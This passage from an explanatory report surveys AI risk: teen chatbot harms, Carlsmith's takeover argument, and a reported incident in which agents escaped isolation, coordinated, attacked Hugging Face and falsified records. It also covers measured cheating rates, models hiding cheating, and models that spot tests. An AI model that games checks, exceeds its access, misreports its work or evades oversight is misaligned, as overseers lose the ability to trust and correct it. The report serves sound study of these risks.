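The 33% comes from a presentation by Robb, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and the figures for conversation and support come from Pew Research Center. The last two rows come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children. It reported that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Since 86% of the children used AI, about 32% of all the children surveyed (0.86 × 0.37) had done so.

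Between an eighth and a third of young people have turned to AI for something personal, depending on the survey's wording and the ages included. The March survey counted anyone who had done so even once. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did. These children are probably closer to the group that critics worry about than the 72% are.

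### Whether chatbots make young people worse

In the same survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported in October that how young people used chatbots was also linked to their mental health.

Common Sense Media acknowledged that lonely children might be seeking support from AI, or that too much AI use might be displacing healthier ways of coping. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between the two. This survey also counted every kind of AI, including search result summaries, which are unlikely to cause loneliness.

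Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 3,800 Chinese adolescents twice, which can help show whether distress or dependence on AI comes first. Their results, published in 2024, showed that anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This supports the doubters' view that distress comes first, although the data came from before companion chatbots were so common.

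The best controlled evidence on heavy use comes from adults. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It is therefore no better than a careful survey as evidence that heavy use causes loneliness, though it is often cited as proof.

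In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. This brief relief could still cause long-term harm if it led people to put less effort into making friends. Nobody seems to have tested this properly on minors, and it would be hard to justify assigning vulnerable children to heavy use to find out.

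OpenAI published an estimate in October 2025 that gives some idea of the number of people at risk. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives:

**0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week**

This figure counts people who brought their distress to ChatGPT, whether or not it harmed them. OpenAI did not give a separate figure for minors and warned that such conversations are so rare that they are difficult to detect and measure. Many suicidal people would be among ChatGPT's users even if it had no effect on them. Bennet's letter cited a finding by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that nearly one in three teenage girls had seriously considered suicide in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

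The number of lawsuits does not measure how common the harm is. Suppose 64% of teenagers have used a chatbot and 1,000 teenagers die by suicide in a year. Even if chatbots made no difference, about 640 of those who died would have used one. Thirty-three lawsuits are few compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but they could undercount the harm because many families never see the conversations or never sue.

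Some young people report that chatbots help them. In a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, about 13% had used AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. In an earlier study of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve some weight, especially from users who would otherwise have talked to nobody. But users would probably also give high ratings to a chatbot that just agreed with them, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good.

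An average could also hide the most serious cases. Chatbots might comfort most distressed teenagers a little and still contribute to the deaths of a few, and a trial with 1,000 participants would be very unlikely to detect such a rare harm. The chat records in the lawsuits are better evidence about rare failures than any survey because they can show how a chatbot responded to one person in a crisis, but they cannot show whether teenagers as a group are better or worse off.

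### Age checks and parental controls

Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after a few weeks of daily time limits, and began checking users' ages. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use the service. Anyone who seems to be under 18 gets a more restricted version, and adults wrongly placed in that version can prove their age.

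Most of the evidence that such measures work comes from the companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test. But if ChatGPT responded badly to even 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, that would be 12,000 people a week.

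Age limits do not seem to keep young children out. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, had used one. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, whose March survey had put the figure for 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%. Some of these children may have used a chatbot with a parent or teacher. But people can use ChatGPT without signing up, and parents cannot link to a child's account if the child has none.

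Parental controls also depend on parents knowing that they are needed. In the March survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Of those who had seen a chatbot produce something they felt was wrong or unsuitable for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult.

One of the newest cases in San Francisco concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, several months after OpenAI introduced its parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and continued the conversation after he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father, Charbel, told reporters that the family had felt he was "totally safe". If the allegations are true, OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 could still fail in much the way the Raines described. It is unclear whether OpenAI's system recognised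 Mathias as a minor.

Character.AI's ban could provide better evidence, because it cut off a large number of teenagers at about the same time. Researchers could compare changes in their loneliness and sleep with changes among teenagers who used other services, and find out how many of those cut off switched to another chatbot. No such study appears to be public.

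## How AI could cause human extinction, and the objections

The most extreme warning of 2023 was that AI could cause human extinction. The one-sentence statement Altman and others signed in May included no explanation of how this could happen, but people who worry about it usually have one of three possibilities in mind.

Someone could deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by building a biological weapon. People could also lose their influence by gradually handing over decisions in business, government and war to AI until they could no longer take them back. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and it could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Finally, AI systems could pursue goals their developers did not intend and gain enough power that people could not stop them. Most of the debate has been about this last possibility,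 usually called AI takeover.

A takeover could begin gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a *Q&A* (2026), suggested that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly," the way a Hemingway character went bankrupt.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument that AI could take over starts from how companies train it. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, but they do not directly choose its goals and cannot reliably inspect them. A system that has learned a slightly different goal from the intended one may behave as intended in training but differently afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power or influence, and harder to achieve if the system is switched off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction, even if it had no hostility towards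 people.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set this out as six premises while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
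| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what civilisation could become | 95% | 5.1% |

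Multiplying the six gives the estimate:

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%**

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only a 40% probability because a system with imperfect goals can still be safe if it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit those situations, restrict the system's abilities and test it first. He expected tests to reveal many problems unless the system actively hid them.

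The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. A disaster of that size would be very far from humanity losing power for good. Before that happened, governments might ban whole types of AI, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors.

The 5% includes outcomes in which people permanently lose power but stay alive, so it is not strictly a probability of extinction. AI systems might go further and kill everyone, either because people were trying to stop them or because they had no reason to preserve the food, water and climate that people need. Carlsmith did not give a separate probability for this further step.

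### Whether multiplying the steps biases the result

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise in his original estimate, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

One criticism is that the method tends to produce low numbers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%. Splitting each step in two and giving all twelve 90% lowers the total to 28%, although the argument has not changed.

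The probability of a late step is also hard to estimate because the estimate must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Anyone judging premise 5 has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's incentive to prevent it. Controlling AI has evidently proved difficult in that world, so a permanent loss of human power should seem more likely there than it does today.

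The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that the premises list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could equally list what must go right for humanity to become safe. If safety required five things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five would be 33%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith shared his work, objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

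Carlsmith replied that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things it depends on. He added versions with fewer premises and with the premises stated positively, but doubted that they removed much of the bias because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate to account for this.

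These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they do not establish a better one. The premises are more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who is certain of the first premise and accepts the other five figures gets 8%, and someone who is certain of the first two and accepts the other four gets 10%. Most of the disagreement between those who think the danger is negligible and those who think it is overwhelming must therefore be about premises 3 to 5.

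### What worries Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had come to think that digital minds might learn better than brains. GPT-4 stored far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, and thousands of copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns. He also thought that an AI system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that gaining control helped with most of them. He could think of few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and his usual example is a baby controlling its mother.

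Yoshua Bengio was more worried about how training rewards could go wrong. His 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* described a system that learns it can get the highest reward by taking over whatever produces the reward. It would then have an incentive to stop people from undoing the change. He also stressed that safe methods would not be enough if even one person or company chose not to use them.

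Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic of the three. He thinks developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so training will almost certainly produce goals the developers did not intend. He argues that a superhuman system would use the Earth's resources for its own ends. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail, but he thinks nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superhuman AI to learn from it. He and Nate Soares made this argument at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

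Yudkowsky's conclusion depends most on the claim that people will have only one chance. If dangerous systems arrive gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker ones, as Carlsmith thought likely.

### "Such AI is far off"

Many doubters in 2023 thought the discussion was premature. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that nobody yet had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars years earlier. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction, and promised to talk to people who thought it could.

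Recent results have greatly weakened this objection. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI reported that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, double the share in March.

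AI still fails at plenty of ordinary work. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a professional on 41% of the real freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. LeCun could also point out that proving theorems is very different from understanding the physical world as a cat does.

But Carlsmith's first premise requires only a machine that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, not one that can do everything a person or a cat can do. His examples of such tasks include scientific research, hacking and persuasion. Models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, taken over a simulated company network at a cost of $168, and out-argued champion debaters by text. There is much less evidence about how good they are at long-term strategy, which a takeover would presumably need.

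### "Nobody would build it if it were dangerous"

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that a human-level AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build one they realised was unsafe. Companies have reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, regulation and their own safety. Anthropic, for example, held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The reply is that people may not realise in time. Carlsmith expected developers to misjudge extremely useful systems. He also expected some to knowingly take risks because a competitor might get ahead or other people would bear most of the harm. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available within weeks of Anthropic's decision.

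The objection also assumes that the danger begins when a company releases a model, but an unreleased model can do damage outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An off switch is also of little use to people who do not know that they need it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

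### "Intelligence is not power"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They separated the invention of a technology from its use in products and its spread through society. In an example from Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences.

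An AI system would therefore gain power only as fast as people gave it, and it would usually have to perform well on less important work first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended making society more resilient in ways that don't depend on predicting what will go wrong.

Carlsmith accepted part of this. Critics often point out that humans, being more intelligent, control the fate of chimpanzees, but he noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. A hostile AI would need money, machines and people's cooperation, and some of its plans would have to wait for physical experiments.

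*AI is not normal technology*, a forum post from May 2026, mainly replies that a technology can change society gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. AI differs from electricity, for example, in that it can make plans. Slow adoption across the economy is also less reassuring if a takeover could begin inside an AI company, which adopts its own models before anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an organisation granting them access. However, they were attacking a software company over the internet, where AI agents are strongest, and slow adoption still protects power stations, farms and armies well.

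### "People are the danger, not machines"

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever harm a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. They also thought the greatest risks of technology had always come from the people who controlled it. They added that signatories who really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once.

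They were probably right that misuse would come before takeover. People have already used AI for espionage and blackmail, while no AI system has come close to taking over anything. But that does not make takeover any less likely later. Misuse is also less likely to end in extinction, because most people who misuse AI want money or influence and need a functioning society to enjoy it, and very few want everyone dead, whereas an AI system might not need people at all.

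The demand to shut the data centres is a stronger objection to anyone who thinks present models could kill everyone than to Bengio, who feared later systems and supported slowing down before those systems existed. Lazar and colleagues made a more lasting point when they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many cases of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power against its developers' wishes. The July 2026 break-in is the closest example so far.

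OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

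Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

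METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR believed it had disclosed any removal that mattered.

The columnist Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. She thought such words suggested a mind behind the attack and distracted from weak safeguards and the people responsible for them. The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, also argued that the lesson was not that AI had gone rogue, and warned that self-serving hype would lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

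OpenAI's safeguards were clearly weak, but poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried. Agents joined the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum discussion of the findings, quotes at least one agent that refused and called the activity malicious, so the agents had the information they needed to act differently. These points hold whether or not an AI system has a mind.

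The break-in is much more relevant to some of Carlsmith's premises than to others. It is good evidence that AI agents can plan and divide up work over several days, which is part of premise 1. It is also good evidence for part of premise 3, because a leading company's training had not made its agents stay within their task. But premise 3 is about how hard the problem will be for much more capable systems, and this evidence would matter less if a method fixed the problem next year.

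The incident gives almost no support to premises 4 and 5. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and the activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended. The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. This resembles the first half of the process Bengio described, in which a system tampers with the source of its reward. In the second half, the system stops people from restoring control. METR described nothing like that during the week it studied.

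According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR judged that agents at four leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without permission, but could not make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Soares told The Star, in *When AI goes rogue* (2026), "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on." Whether he is right depends on whether companies improve at preventing such behaviour faster than the models improve at it.

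### How often current models cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system passes an automated check without doing the real task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in the institute's cyber tests, and most did not admit it when asked.

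In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The figures for Grok and Claude come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
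| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Most of this cheating has little to do with seeking power. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space acted as a careless employee might, deleting a large file that another team was still using and finishing without reporting it.

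Cheating rates differ greatly between models of similar ability, and nearly eightfold between two models from the same company, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of premise 3. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a company running 5,000 such tasks a day would see about 40 cases. Cheating is also one of the easier faults to reduce, because developers can detect it, while hidden goals would be much harder to reduce.

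Cheating by AI models can be more than a nuisance. InternetUA described an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

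Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This may help explain how a few agents with impossible tasks turned into hundreds attacking a company, although Vaid's experiments involved far simpler situations.

### Models that suspect a test

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. According to Help Net Security, one of the results behind the rating came from a deliberately weakened test environment, where Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

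That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When the AI Security Institute tested an early version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

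Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Imagine a model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, researchers will see it misbehave in:

**0.04 × 10% = 0.4% of tests**

The true rate outside tests could then be 25 times higher. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 works this way, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave no differently as a result. But models sometimes change their answers when they know they are being tested, as they did in Chupilkin's war scenarios. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was when models did not notice they were being tested.

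### Whether warnings lead to correction

Carlsmith expected weaker AI systems to cause frightening incidents before any catastrophe. One reason his estimate of the risk was not higher was that people might respond adequately to those incidents. The break-in is an early test of whether they will.

Members of Congress demanded urgent action in response, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. METR, which had already documented dozens of such incidents at the major AI companies, called for companies to log them systematically and have the worst ones investigated, preferably by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as mostly a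 lobbying effort.

The effect on the models themselves is less clear. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's next major model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. The institute simulated every action and switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result does not show what the model could have done in public use. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests measure different behaviour, so they cannot show whether OpenAI fixed the problem between September and November.

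## How the probability of catastrophe is estimated

People often express their worry about AI as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that more people began asking about it in September 2026, after a warning from an Anthropic researcher. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher at the company put the probability of such an outcome within ten years at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave no number but now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

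An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so p(doom) measures how strongly a person believes it will happen. Some people assign probabilities more accurately than others. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about ten should happen. If 40 happen, the forecaster's estimates were too low. But this test needs many events with known outcomes, and extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

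Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. The other main methods are surveying large numbers of AI researchers and asking people who have made accurate forecasts on other subjects.

### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of the question.

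| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as for the first question, and the 78% answer alone accounts for almost half of the mean. The median better represents what a typical researcher thinks. The mean takes into account how worried people are, but a small group can change it a lot.

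The median estimate was twice as high in the second version, which asked only about extinction caused by losing control of AI. That is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

Wording can have a far larger effect than this. In a related study, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

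Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thought that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and pointed out that only one study had found such an extreme effect. This is a good answer for people who already have a number in mind, but many probably don't until they are asked for one.

### Who answered, and what they meant

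Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which would bias the results if worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a special interest in the danger did not produce the overall median.

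The same check also shows that some of the answers are close to first thoughts, which is a weakness. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A researcher can know how to train a model without knowing whether governments would respond to an early disaster.

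*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a version of the first question, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference from the researchers' 5%, but most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

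The survey's 5% figure covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so newspapers are inaccurate when they shorten it to "a 5% chance of extinction", as they often do. AI Impacts acknowledged that literal extinction might account for only a small part of the 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

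The results had barely changed since the previous round in 2022, when the medians for the first two questions were also 5% and 10%. The next round took place in late 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a different approach, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI or other dangers, such as nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events over a few months or years. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others improve.

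The organisers could not base a prize on whether humanity survives until 2100, so for such distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages forecasters to take other people's views seriously, but a group that shares a mistake can still score well.

The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4%, and the AI experts' was about 3%. The experts' figure is not directly comparable with the survey's 5%, which also covers disempowerment and mostly has no time limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained that the two groups were meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and agree on an estimate. After months of argument, neither group had changed its estimate much.

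There are reasons to distrust both experts' and superforecasters' estimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters built their records on questions with quick answers, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually correct, and that habit could fail badly on a new technology.

The disagreement may also be too deep for debate to settle. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a tool under human control, compared their view with the fast-takeover scenario *AI 2027*. They thought it was hard to find a middle ground, and hard for anyone committed to one view to understand the other.

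### The forecasters' record on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
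| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were more cautious, did so by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

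These results do not show whose view of extinction to trust, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Many came from the institute's newer panel, LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

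The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys were even worse on mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. In the 2024 round they expected this in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result.

Todd judged that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. But progress was rapid during the 18 months he considered, which makes anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress look accurate.

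### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI must have underestimated the danger too. But a forecast of extinction combines at least two judgements:

**chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance that dangerously capable AI arrives by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it does**

If a superforecaster's 0.4% came from a 50% chance that such AI arrives and a 0.8% chance of catastrophe if it does, becoming certain of its arrival would raise the total only to 0.8%. Faster progress alone could raise the estimate from 0.4% to 3% only if the forecaster had initially put the chance of arrival at no more than 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 13%. Most of the gap between the groups could therefore remain even if everyone agreed about progress.

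The two judgements affect each other. If capable AI arrives decades earlier than expected, developers and governments have less time to make it safe, which is a reason to raise the probability of catastrophe as well. It also seems fair to trust people a little less on a subject that has repeatedly surprised them.

Todd noted, however, that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People can underestimate what a model can do while correctly judging, or even overestimating, its effects.

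### Forecasts of the biology trial

Active Site's trial compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Its result was much more closely related to a real danger than a mathematics score is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These are the median forecasts, with the real results in the last row.

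| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
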